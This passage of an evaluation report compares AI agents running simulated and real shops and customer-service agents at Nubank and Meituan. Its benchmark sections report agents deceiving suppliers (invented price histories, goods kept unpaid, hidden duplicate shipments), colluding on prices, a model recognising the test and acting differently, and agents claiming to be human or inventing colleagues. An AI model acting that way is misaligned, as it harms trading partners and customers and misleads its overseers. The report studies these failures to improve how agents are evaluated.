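*D* is the real demand for that day, *w* is the share that falls in that hour, *r* depends on the shop's star rating, and *ℓ* is the visibility of the listing. The last term compares the agent's price with a reference price. If the elasticity ε is 2, a price 10% above the reference reduces orders by about 17%. A new listing starts at 20% of normal visibility and takes 14 days to reach its peak, so replacing a product loses some sales even when the new one is better.

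The agent can see supplier problems sooner than some customer problems. A supplier may change its price, withdraw a product or ship late. These disruptions last one to four weeks, and the agent can see them as soon as it checks. A customer may cancel, ask for a refund, return the product or leave a bad review. The simulator determines whether any of these will happen when the customer places the order, but reveals each one only when it happens, which can be a week after delivery.

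A single bad review can reduce demand for every product in the shop. A new shop has a rating of 4.0 with a weight of 20, as if 20 earlier orders had averaged that score. A bad review counts as a score of 1 with a weight of 2, so a bad review on the first order lowers the rating to (20 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 22 = 3.73. The shop then drops from four stars to three, which cuts demand by 20%. A normal order scores 4.5 with a weight of 1, so three of them would restore the fourth star. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol lowered prices on its most reliable products to get more normal orders and recover its rating.

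The final score is the shop's net assets: cash, the deposit, money spent on orders in transit, and sales income not yet received. The agent gets no credit for good decisions along the way. If unpaid fines use up the deposit, the shop closes permanently.

### What the models earned, and who they were compared with

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two agent frameworks, three times each, for a total of 48 runs. ReAct is a minimal harness that gives the model only the shop's tools. Hermes adds code execution, planning, longer-term memory and written skills that the agent can revise. These are some of the average results:

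| Operator | Framework | Final net assets | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Dashboard | ¥217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | ¥59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | ¥52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | ¥40,890 | 996 | 51.3% |
| Simple program | None | ¥24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ReAct | ¥20,660 | 925 | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReAct | ¥6,560 | 450 | 41.9% |

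The best combination of model and framework, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of the human average. In ReAct, the same model ranked sixth of the eight models and earned less than the simple program, which only removes unsold or disrupted products and replaces them using keywords from the daily market report. That program beat six of the 16 combinations. A merchant choosing a model from these results would need to run it in the same framework.

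Qwen3.7-Max's first place is also uncertain. Its three runs in Hermes had a standard deviation of about ¥33,000, five times its average lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

The human participants were three people with no experience of running an online shop. Each used a dashboard to complete one simulated year over five calendar days. On average, they made far more in the simulated shop than any of the tested configurations. Three people are too few to establish how well people do in general, and because all three were beginners, the comparison doesn't show how far the models are from a professional merchant.

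The ratio also exaggerates the difference in day-to-day performance, because a shop can reinvest its earnings. Everyone started with ¥3,000, including the deposit. At a constant rate, a shop would need to grow 0.82% a day to reach ¥59,460 and 1.18% a day to reach ¥217,610. Growth in the simulation was not constant, but the example shows how a daily rate about 30% lower can leave a shop with 73% less at the end of the year.

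The people earned more by selling more. They had about as many products listed as Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes and a lower profit margin, but took nearly five times as many orders. Tool use alone doesn't explain the difference in earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct used its tools in almost every turn and made 7,257 tool calls, compared with 8,311 for the people, yet finished with less than a fifth of their assets.

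Product choice probably explains more of the gap. In June, the average product in the human shops was in more demand than 56% of the catalogue. In December and January, that figure was above 80%. The people also started selling more expensive products as their cash grew, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in much the same price range.

### Failures that build up over months

Shi and colleagues found that some agents gradually stopped managing the shop. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct used a shop tool in 68% of its turns in the first quarter but only 23% in the last. Supplier checks grew from 14% to 34% of the tool calls it still made, so it was increasingly responding to disruptions and doing little to find new products or adjust prices.

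Other agents stayed active but followed a bad strategy. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. In the simulator, each listing has its own demand. The agent went from 47 listings on day 54 to three on day 322.

Perception, planning and action describe parts of these failures:

| Failure | Nearest stage | What the stage label leaves out |
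|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro left products unchanged after customers got refunds | Perception or planning | The agent had to connect a late result with an earlier choice |
| Claude Opus 4.8 removed nearly all its products | Planning | A mistaken belief persisted for months |
| Qwen3.7-Max thought day 285 was the last day and stopped filling empty listings | Perception | Its instructions gave the right date, but it later misremembered |
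| Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover | Planning | It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns |
| Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct became less active | None | The harm came from work it didn't do |

A tester who marks individual decisions could miss the last failure, because every supplier check might be correct. Tracking activity by month would reveal it. Shi and colleagues measure the share of turns with at least one tool call in each 30-day period and report the lowest share. The people scored 100%, while the models in Hermes scored between 17.8% and 66.1%. A low score is a reason to read the run, but an agent could raise its score with pointless lookups.

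The replacement method used for service agents could help find the cause of a long decline. A tester could restore Claude Opus 4.8's shop to its state on day 200, delete the mistaken belief from the agent's notes and conversation history, and let the agent continue. If it listed more products than an otherwise identical run that kept the belief, the tester would know that memory contributed to the decline. A fresh planning question about the same shop would not test this.

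### Bargaining, fraud and running out of cash

Unlike MerchantBench, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes both supplier bargaining and supplier fraud. The agent, which starts with ¥100,000, also buys stock in advance and can run up to four online stores. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent, and some of these can be detected only when they deliver defective goods or too few items. A program determines what price each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decision into words, so the agent can't talk a supplier into a price the program would reject.

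Eighteen models each completed five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, an average of ¥1.43 million, although 18.5% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.12% with them and bargained best, but finished with ¥259,000. Avoiding fraud and negotiating well were not enough to make a large profit, so a merchant who cares about these skills needs scores for them separate from the final balance.

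Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 shops failed on day 17, before they had received any money from sales, which is a more severe form of the problem with the lamps. Across all runs, shops had overdrawn bank accounts on 177 days. On 66 of those days, the agent could have covered the shortfall by transferring money from the shop's account on the sales platform.

Most models also failed to use what they had learned about prices. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent bought an item again from the same honest supplier. They measured how far each price exceeded the best one the agent had already paid, then repeated the calculation with the prices in random order. For 16 of the 18 models, the excess was larger in the actual order, so a good early price did not lead to good later ones. The supplier's opening offer varied between purchases, which may explain some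 of this, but its lowest acceptable price stayed the same.

### The latest Vending-Bench results

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. According to Epoch AI, the second version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. Language models play the suppliers, so the same offer can get different replies in different runs.

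GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. In later tests, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's balance is roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. The 27.3% in MerchantBench is similar, but it is relative to the average of three beginners rather than an estimate of skilled play.

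An agent can reach a high balance dishonestly. All three models in the September test deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. The benchmark's score counts only money, so it can reward behaviour that would get a real merchant sued. A company using such a test could adopt Meituan's list of forbidden acts and fail any run that contains one.

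Competition between agents can lead to behaviour that cannot occur when an agent is tested alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version in which three agents ran competing machines and could email each other. They began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was a test question. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and ranked 12th. If suspicion caused the cautious buying, which the report doesn't establish, the score would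 understate how well the model might run a shop it believed was real.

Different simulations can also rank the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly on Vending-Bench 2, at $10,937 and $9,619, and each score has a margin of error of more than $1,000. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with more than five times as much money as Opus 4.7. Qwen3.7-Max came first in MerchantBench when it used Hermes, but 13th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench. The tests differ in their products, rules and harnesses, so a merchant has little reason to expect a ranking from one to hold in their own shop.

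### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, which tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a real setting instead of a simulation by putting it in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose products, set prices and talked with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

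The shop lost money. The agent priced metal cubes below cost without checking what they cost, ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that sold online for $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

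For about a day, the agent also claimed to be a person. It said it had signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at the fictional home address of the Simpsons, and it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not find out what triggered this.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar problems across seven real vending machines with more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent accepted $1,000 for them. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion. Other agents invented things to satisfy a questioner, including an automated purchasing tool and a four-person pricing team.

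The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic gave the agent customer records and better search tools, and made sure it could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also told the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers such procedures among the most useful changes.

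Another agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so an operator who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the improvement doesn't show how much better the newer models were at running a shop. Running two models at the same time on similar machines, then swapping them, would separate the model's effect from most of the other effects.

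### What the simulations did not include

The original Vending-Bench came before Project Vend. As Fan and colleagues note, it had already exposed agents' failure to stay coherent over long runs, and the return of the discount codes is a real example. Later simulations could draw on what happened in real shops, so they were not independent predictions of it. The table compares where each kind of failure has appeared:

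| Failure | Simulated shops | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting earlier decisions or facts | Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the year | The office agent brought back discounts it had ended |
| Poor buying or pricing | Most agents failed to build on good supplier prices | The office agent sold metal cubes below cost |
| Dishonesty | Agents deceived suppliers to save money | Agents invented tools and colleagues to satisfy people |
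| Giving in to persuasive customers | Not possible in MerchantBench, where a formula determines purchases | An agent sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 |
| Disregarding the law | Competing agents began to coordinate prices, which is illegal for real competitors in the US | The agents nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law bans |
| Managing staff | No staff to manage in MerchantBench | An agent offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage |

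For a service business, MerchantBench's most important omission is customers who bargain. Nobody in the simulation can ask for a discount, so an agent could do well there and still lose a shop's profits by granting too many. Adding simulated customers like those in τ-bench to the year-long shop would test both how an agent runs the business and how it handles customers, although running that many conversations would be expensive.

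The real shops' customers were also unusual, since many worked at AI companies and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, several times a day at each location. Andon Labs acknowledges that this makes the trials less realistic. Ordinary shoppers would probably find fewer weaknesses, but one who found a trick could share it with thousands of others. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free products when Anthropic let them run the same test.

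Human help has the opposite effect and makes the agents look more capable. People carried out purchases, reviewed outgoing emails and corrected mistakes before they grew, but nobody steps in when a simulated shop is about to go bankrupt.

Managing staff became a larger part of the work in April 2026, when Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to $100,000 to spend and instructions to make a profit. It posted jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people, but SFist (2026) reported that it failed to schedule any of them for opening day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that the agent placed large, unnecessary orders. A week later, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that pay was unequal and that the shop had not yet made a profit, though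 the lack of profit is normal for a new shop.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now scores agents on real profit. Agents come up with their own businesses and run them with real money. One business, which sells same-day funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business has made four and lost $177. Selling to real customers avoids the question of whether a simulated market is realistic, but with so few sales, the agents' ranking can depend on luck.

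### Experiments with sales as the outcome

None of these shops had a comparison group, so their accounts can't show how much a person or a simple program would have earned running the same shop. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) uses a stronger design, with randomised experiments covering millions of users and products at a large cross-border online retailer. In 2023 and 2024, the retailer added generative AI to seven workflows across customer service, product matching, advertising and services for sellers, and the experiments measured the short-term effect on sales.

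Even so, each experiment tests only one part of the business, while the retailer's staff and existing systems still run the rest. Higher sales from better product matching, for example, would not show that an agent could manage stock and cash for a year. Sales can also rise while profit falls, if the extra orders come from discounts or lead to more returns.

A merchant could use the same design to test an agent that makes buying and pricing decisions, by giving it a random half of the products and leaving the rest to staff. Each half would need its own budget, or the agent could spend most of the shared cash on its own products, leave staff short of stock, and appear to be the better merchant. The two halves should also contain different kinds of goods where possible, because a price cut on the agent's lamps could take customers from the lamps that staff manage. The trial would have to run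 until the accounts included late returns and unsold stock.

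## Comparing test scores with results from live service

An A/B test shows which version of an agent does better with real customers, but not whether the company could have predicted the result from its offline test. Nubank, a digital bank, and Meituan have both published figures that help answer that question.

### How to measure predictive validity

A company can measure the predictive validity of its test in five steps:

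1. **Freeze the test.** The team fixes the cases, the simulated customer, the judge's instructions and the formula for the final score. It also chooses one live measure in advance, because among several measures one may match the scores by luck.
2. **Score several versions.** They should differ in quality, and some should score badly but still be safe to release.
3. **Release each version to a random share of customers.** A control, usually the agent already in service, handles the rest during the same period.
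4. **Calculate two differences for each version.** One is its test score minus the control's score. The other is its live result minus the control's live result in the same period.
5. **Compare the two sets of differences.**

The control has to serve customers during the same period as the version being tested, because live results change with the season. Suppose version 2 satisfies 86% of customers in October, when the control satisfies 85%. Version 3 satisfies 80% in December, when couriers are slow and the control satisfies only 77%. Version 3 has a lower satisfaction rate than version 2, but it beats the control by three points, while version 2 beats it by only one.

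A simple way to compare the differences is Spearman's rank correlation. The team ranks the *n* versions by test score, ranks them again by live difference, and takes the gap *d* between each version's two ranks. The correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 if test scores and live results rank the agent versions identically, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. With few versions, a high value can easily occur by chance. Two unrelated rankings of four versions will match exactly one time in 24. To pass the usual 5% significance threshold, the correlation must reach 0.886 with six versions, about 0.65 with ten and about 0.45 with twenty.

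Each live result also needs enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 85% to 88%, a company needs about 2,000 ratings each for the new version and the control. If one customer in ten leaves a rating, each version needs about 20,000 conversations.

The team should also count how often the version that scored higher on the test did worse in live service. A company can tolerate some error in the estimated size of an improvement, but a wrong ranking can lead it to choose the worse version.

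### Three live measures

Companies commonly judge live service by one or more of these:

- **Satisfaction rating.** Customers rate the conversation, often from one to five stars. Meituan reports the share of ratings that are four or five stars.
- **Transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS).** Right after a contact, the company asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service. In the standard version, customers answer from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. It runs from −100 to 100.
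- **Self-service rate.** This is the share of requests that customers resolve without a human worker.

A change in tNPS can look larger than the change in customers' opinions. If 10 in every 100 customers move from the lowest group to the highest, tNPS rises by 20 points, because the highest group gains 10 percentage points and the lowest loses 10.

An agent can also raise its ratings by handing hard cases to staff. Suppose 80 of 100 customers have easy problems and 20 have hard ones, and the agent satisfies 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Overall satisfaction is 80%. If the agent hands over all 20 hard cases, satisfaction among the customers it still serves rises to 90%, but the self-service rate falls by up to 20 points. A company needs to look at both figures to see this change.

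### How Nubank built its judges

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents at Nubank. The one it covers in most detail answers customers who ask where their new bank card is. Much as in the missing-parcel case, the agent looks up the delivery, asks about the address, and orders a replacement if it can't solve the problem.

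Nubank built five LLM judges for this agent, each checking one aspect of a conversation. Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures labelled real conversations as passes or failures and wrote down their reasons. Their majority verdict became the reference answer.

The team began with short, hand-written instructions for each judge and then improved them with an automatic method called GEPA. A strong model, GPT-5.1, read the judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' reasons and proposed new instructions, and the program kept the ones that worked best. The judge itself was a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. The accuracy figures below come from the 30% of conversations that the team kept out of this process:

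| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always giving the commoner verdict | First instructions | Improved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent failed to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Whether it collected the delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Whether it checked the delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Whether its replies were concise | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
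| Whether it resolved the request completely | 90 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The address judge's first instructions, for example, led it to fail agents that hadn't asked for an address even when the customer had confirmed the one on file. It also failed agents when nobody needed a replacement card. The improved instructions, expanded from about 12 lines to 80, require the judge to rule out both situations first.

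The judge's 88.9% accuracy comes from a test on only 27 conversations, 30% of a set of 90. It got 24 right, while a judge that always gave the same verdict would have got 21. The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 96%. Gupta and colleagues report a margin of zero, but that measures how much the result varied across five runs of the judge, not how much it might vary with other conversations.

The judge of delivery data is wrong more than a quarter of the time, but it could still rank versions correctly. Suppose it misjudges 27% of good conversations and 27% of bad ones. If the true failure rate falls from 40% to 20%, the measured rate falls from 45% to 36%. The measured improvement is less than half the true one, but it is in the right direction. This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every version. If a new version's writing style makes its mistakes harder to detect,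 the measured improvement may not be real.

The team also had seven models apply the reissue judge's instructions. Under the first version, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.109). Under the improved version, kappa reached 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3. This is good evidence that the instructions became clearer, but the models' judgments can match each other and still differ from the analysts'.

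The paper reports that GPT-4.1 mini, with the first instructions, gave every test conversation the same verdict on reissues. Because the conversations were split almost evenly between passes and failures, its accuracy should have been about 50%, but the accuracy results list 77.8%. The improvement from rewriting the instructions may therefore be larger or smaller than the table implies.

### Eleven versions of the card-delivery agent

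Nubank numbered its versions V0 to V10. V0 could search help pages and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions added a step-by-step procedure, tools for tracking deliveries, a way to detect frustrated customers, the ability to reissue cards, and limits on reply length. Nubank released each new version to 1% of customers first, then raised the share.

In live service, tNPS rose by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29 points. The agent probably didn't improve its ratings by passing hard cases to people, because the self-service rate rose too. Its tNPS was still 10 points below that of Nubank's expert human staff. The paper describes the control inconsistently, as earlier versions of the agent in one place and as the bank's older support system in another, and it gives no confidence intervals for the gains.

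Gupta and colleagues also compared each version's average failure rate, as scored by the judges, with its tNPS. V8 and V10 improved the most offline, with failure rates 20 to 25 points below V0's, and had the largest gains in live tNPS. V6 barely improved on either measure. They conclude that this way of developing an agent "reliably predicts production impact".

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the live gains. The paper plots the versions and calls the correlation strong, but it reports no coefficient. Including V0 also widens the range of performance, because V0 has no tools, and an agent without tools will do worse than one with tools on almost any test and with almost any customer. A correlation across such a wide range doesn't show that the judges could tell which of two good versions, such as V8 and V10, is better.

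Nubank also used the judges' scores to drop weak versions before release. This is sensible protection for customers, but it means live results can't show whether the judges gave low scores to versions customers would have liked. If a team drops the ten worst-scoring of 20 versions, the scores of the other ten could match the live results well even if three of the dropped versions would have pleased customers. To check for this, a company could release a few low-scoring versions to 1% of customers, choosing ones whose faults are harmless, such as long replies.

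The test wasn't independent of development either, because the team used the failures that the judges found to decide what to change next. That is a good way to improve an agent, but over many rounds the agent can start to satisfy its judges in ways that customers don't notice. A separate set of judges that the developers never see would make a fairer test.

When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, live results improved and failures fell on every check except conciseness. GPT-5 wrote longer answers, so a company that tracked only conciseness, instead of averaging all the checks, would have kept the older model.

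### The same improvement offline, very different gains live

Nubank's other agents offer a further check. The paper reports these results for all five:

| Agent | Change in failures offline | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | tNPS compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | Average down by 20 to 25 points | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | Down by 3.5 points | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
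| Credit limits | Two rates down by 15.0 and 11.3 points | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | Down; no figure | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | Down; no figure | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Failures fell and tNPS rose for all five agents, which is the direction their offline scores had predicted. But all five versions had passed their offline tests, and the table includes no agent whose scores predicted a decline.

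The gains in tNPS were not proportional to the drops in failures. The card-delivery agent gained 1.5 to 1.9 points of tNPS for each point that failures fell. At that rate, the debt agent would have gained about 5 or 6 points, but it gained 40. The credit-limit agent would have gained 17 to 28, but it gained 4.5.

Gupta and colleagues' claim about correlation concerns versions of one agent, and each agent has its own judges and starting point. Within the card-delivery agent, fewer failures may well have meant happier customers. But a manager planning a sixth agent can't use these results to estimate how much a given offline improvement would improve live results.

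### Meituan's six versions

Meituan's report on CARE is more useful for checking whether test scores predict live results because it publishes the scores of every version of the model. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in its customer service with a smaller model of its own. It trained six versions and tested each on the same 559 frozen cases. GPT-5.4 kept serving some customers while each version served others, so every period has a control.

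Jiang and colleagues report two offline measures. Simulation accuracy is the share of cases that the agent passes. A second inspection reads the same conversations for bad decisions along the way, including poor service and breaches of policy that the pass rule doesn't cover. The combined score gives the two equal weight:

combined score = ½ × (simulation accuracy + 100 − bad-decision rate)

The live gap is the new model's satisfaction rate minus GPT-5.4's in the same period, in percentage points:

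| Version | Period in 2026 | Simulation accuracy | Bad-decision rate | Combined score | Live gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | Jul 30–Aug 11 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | Aug 11–18 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | Aug 18–27 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | Aug 27–Sep 4 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | Sep 10–24 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | Oct 5–15 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |
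| GPT-5.4 | All periods | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | Control |

The paper doesn't correlate the offline scores with the live gaps, but the published figures are enough to do so. For the combined score, V0's two ranks differ by 2, those of V1 and V2 differ by 1, and the others match. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The table below also counts how often each score moved in the same direction as the live gap from one version to the next:

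| Offline score | Rank correlation with the live gap | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | 0.37 | 2 of 5 |
| Bad-decision rate (lower is better) | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Combined score | 0.83 | 4 of 5 |

With six versions, none of these correlations reaches the 0.886 threshold for statistical significance. The combined score's correlation comes close. If there were no relation, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 6% of the time.

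However, the correlation of 0.83 is weaker evidence for the test than it looks. Meituan promotes a version only if its combined score is at least as good as that of the version in service. The published scores rise every time, so ranking the versions by combined score gives the same order as ranking them by release date. A forecaster who ignored the test and guessed that each version would beat the one before would also get a correlation of 0.83 and correctly predict the direction of four of the five changes. To find out whether the test predicts live results better than release order does, Meituan would have to release some versions whose combined scores had fallen.

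The results are a reason not to rely on simulation accuracy alone. Accuracy peaked with V3 and fell with both V4 and V5, but customers rated those two versions about as highly as GPT-5.4. A company that required accuracy to rise with every release would have rejected V4 and V5, the two best versions.

The bad-decision rate can also mislead when used alone. The failed training version that immediately handed off every conversation had a rate of 1.88%, lower than V5's, because an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to make a mistake. V1 is a milder case. Its bad-decision rate in the offline test was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's (4.35% against 4.60%), but its live satisfaction was 8 points lower.

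The combined score avoids this error, since it put all six versions below GPT-5.4. V5 scored 96.07 against GPT-5.4's 96.10, and the difference between them in live service was too small to distinguish from chance. These results support the test better than the correlation does, because they compare each version with the control and don't depend on release order.

### The step from V0 to V1

Every offline score improved from V0 to V1, but the live gap widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points. This is the clearest example in the data of offline and live results moving in opposite directions, though it could be due to chance.

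Accuracy improved by 0.12 percentage points, less than the 0.18 points that a single case out of 559 accounts for. The number of cases with a bad decision fell from about 36 to 24, but two equally good versions could differ by that much by chance.

The live figures are uncertain too, because few customers left ratings. Jiang and colleagues report *p*-values for V0, V4 and V5, which imply a standard error of roughly two points for each gap. If V1's gap has a similar standard error, the change of 3.45 points between V0 and V1 is only a little larger than its own standard error. V1 was also live for only one week.

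By the same rough calculation, noise in the ratings accounts for about a third of the variation among the six live gaps, so even a perfect offline test would not match those gaps perfectly. Meituan could get a better answer from the same number of versions by running each for longer or asking more customers for ratings.

It could also compare scores and ratings separately for each type of request. In V5's period, the new model did better than GPT-5.4 on complaints about food quality (by 5.87 points) and late deliveries (4.33), and worse on refunds and compensation (3.29). These figures are based on few ratings. If more data showed the same pattern, and the new model had also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the test's food-quality cases and lower on its refund cases, the test would have correctly predicted a specific pattern that would be hard to explain by release order.

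Meituan claims less for its offline test than Nubank does. Jiang and colleagues write that Meituan's simulated test does not extrapolate to satisfaction among real customers, so they require a live comparison and a person's approval before a new version takes over. Gupta and colleagues write that Nubank's method reduces the need for expensive online experiments. On the evidence from both companies, it is safer to use offline tests to choose which versions to try live than to replace the live trial.

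### Results from other products

Companies that run many experiments have studied the same question in products other than customer service. Their results differ widely.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found no significant correlation between five offline benchmarks and A/B test results after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Microsoft ran full A/B tests on 20 versions of the model, which suggests edits while a programmer types. It analysed the two development phases separately because they had different controls, so most comparisons included eight to ten experiments.

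In the first phase, versions that scored higher on a benchmark of common editing situations also had more suggestions dismissed by programmers. The rank correlation, 0.84, was one of the strongest found. Those versions tended to show more suggestions overall, so the benchmark may partly have rewarded making suggestions more often. On another benchmark, which the team had designed to predict live outcomes, higher scores went with fewer dismissals in both phases (−0.71 and −0.45), but the 95% interval for the second phase ran from −0.92 to +0.34.

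The benchmarks may still be useful despite this null result, because a moderate relation would usually go undetected with so few experiments. But the result does show that a large company with careful benchmarks and randomised tests can lack proof that its offline scores predict what users do.

Meta has the most thorough procedure. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict whether a new version of a conversational assistant will make people use it more. The team fitted a formula to past A/B tests, using an offline score and other facts known before release, then applied the formula unchanged to later experiments. They computed every prediction before its experiment began, but chose how to analyse the results afterwards.

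The main test covers 113 comparisons between a new version and its control, from eight experiments. The live result was clearly up or down in 68 of them. The frozen formula predicted a clear change 75 times and was right 58 times. In the other 17 cases the live result was too uncertain to call, so the formula never predicted the opposite of a clear live result. The raw offline score predicted a clear change 72 times, but was right only 24 times and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

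Most of this improvement comes from including in the formula whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the control. All 31 comparisons in which the raw score predicted the wrong direction were among the 35 between tiers. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the formula got 25 predictions right and the raw score 23, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator comparing two similar versions of its agent is making a within-tier comparison, for which past experiments helped much less.

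The outcome Meta measures, how much people use the assistant, also differs from good service. Meta usually wants more use, but a customer whose refund has arrived has no reason to come back, so a service agent could score well on this measure while failing to solve problems. Customer service can use the same procedure but needs a different formula.

Meta's researchers also compared their method with five other offline evaluators that teams at the company already used. On the same 157 comparisons, they measured F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of clear live changes that the evaluator found. The frozen method reached 72.4%, and the best of the other five reached 46.7%. One of the five scored 0% because it didn't correctly predict any of the clear changes.

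Kuaishou, the video platform whose conversations were used in Mix-Ecom, reports a stronger relation for online shopping. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade proposed changes to the platform's product recommendations, and compared the grades with A/B test results. The correlations ranged from 0.49 for feasibility to 0.74 for technical correctness. When a change that raised the main business measure was paired with one that lowered it, the change that raised it had the higher correctness grade about 88% of the time. The paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of changes covered, and the model graded written proposals, not conversations with customers.

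*SimGym* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to test design changes to online shops. These shoppers, modelled on a merchant's real customers, browse two versions of a shop, and the researchers compare how often simulated and real shoppers add products to the basket. They conclude that the simulation can reliably predict the outcome of an A/B test. They also write that no earlier work had established that a simulation could predict real behaviour in live online retail.

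*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) defines "predictive validity" as how well a ranking on one set of test cases predicts the ranking on another, which is easier to measure than how well it predicts live results. In a contest where 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning, based on 20 teams, and −0.13 for execution, based on 13. The execution result is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.64 to +0.45. A test that fails this check is unlikely to predict live results either, but passing only shows that it predicts rankings on another set of test cases.

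### What is known about EComStage

No published study appears to relate EComStage scores to live results. Zhao and colleagues describe their offline results as guidance for real deployments but report no satisfaction ratings, self-service rates or sales for any model. It is therefore unknown whether a model with a higher average would serve Xiaohongshu's customers better. There is even less evidence for the merchant-oriented tasks, since Nubank and Meituan both measured service to consumers.

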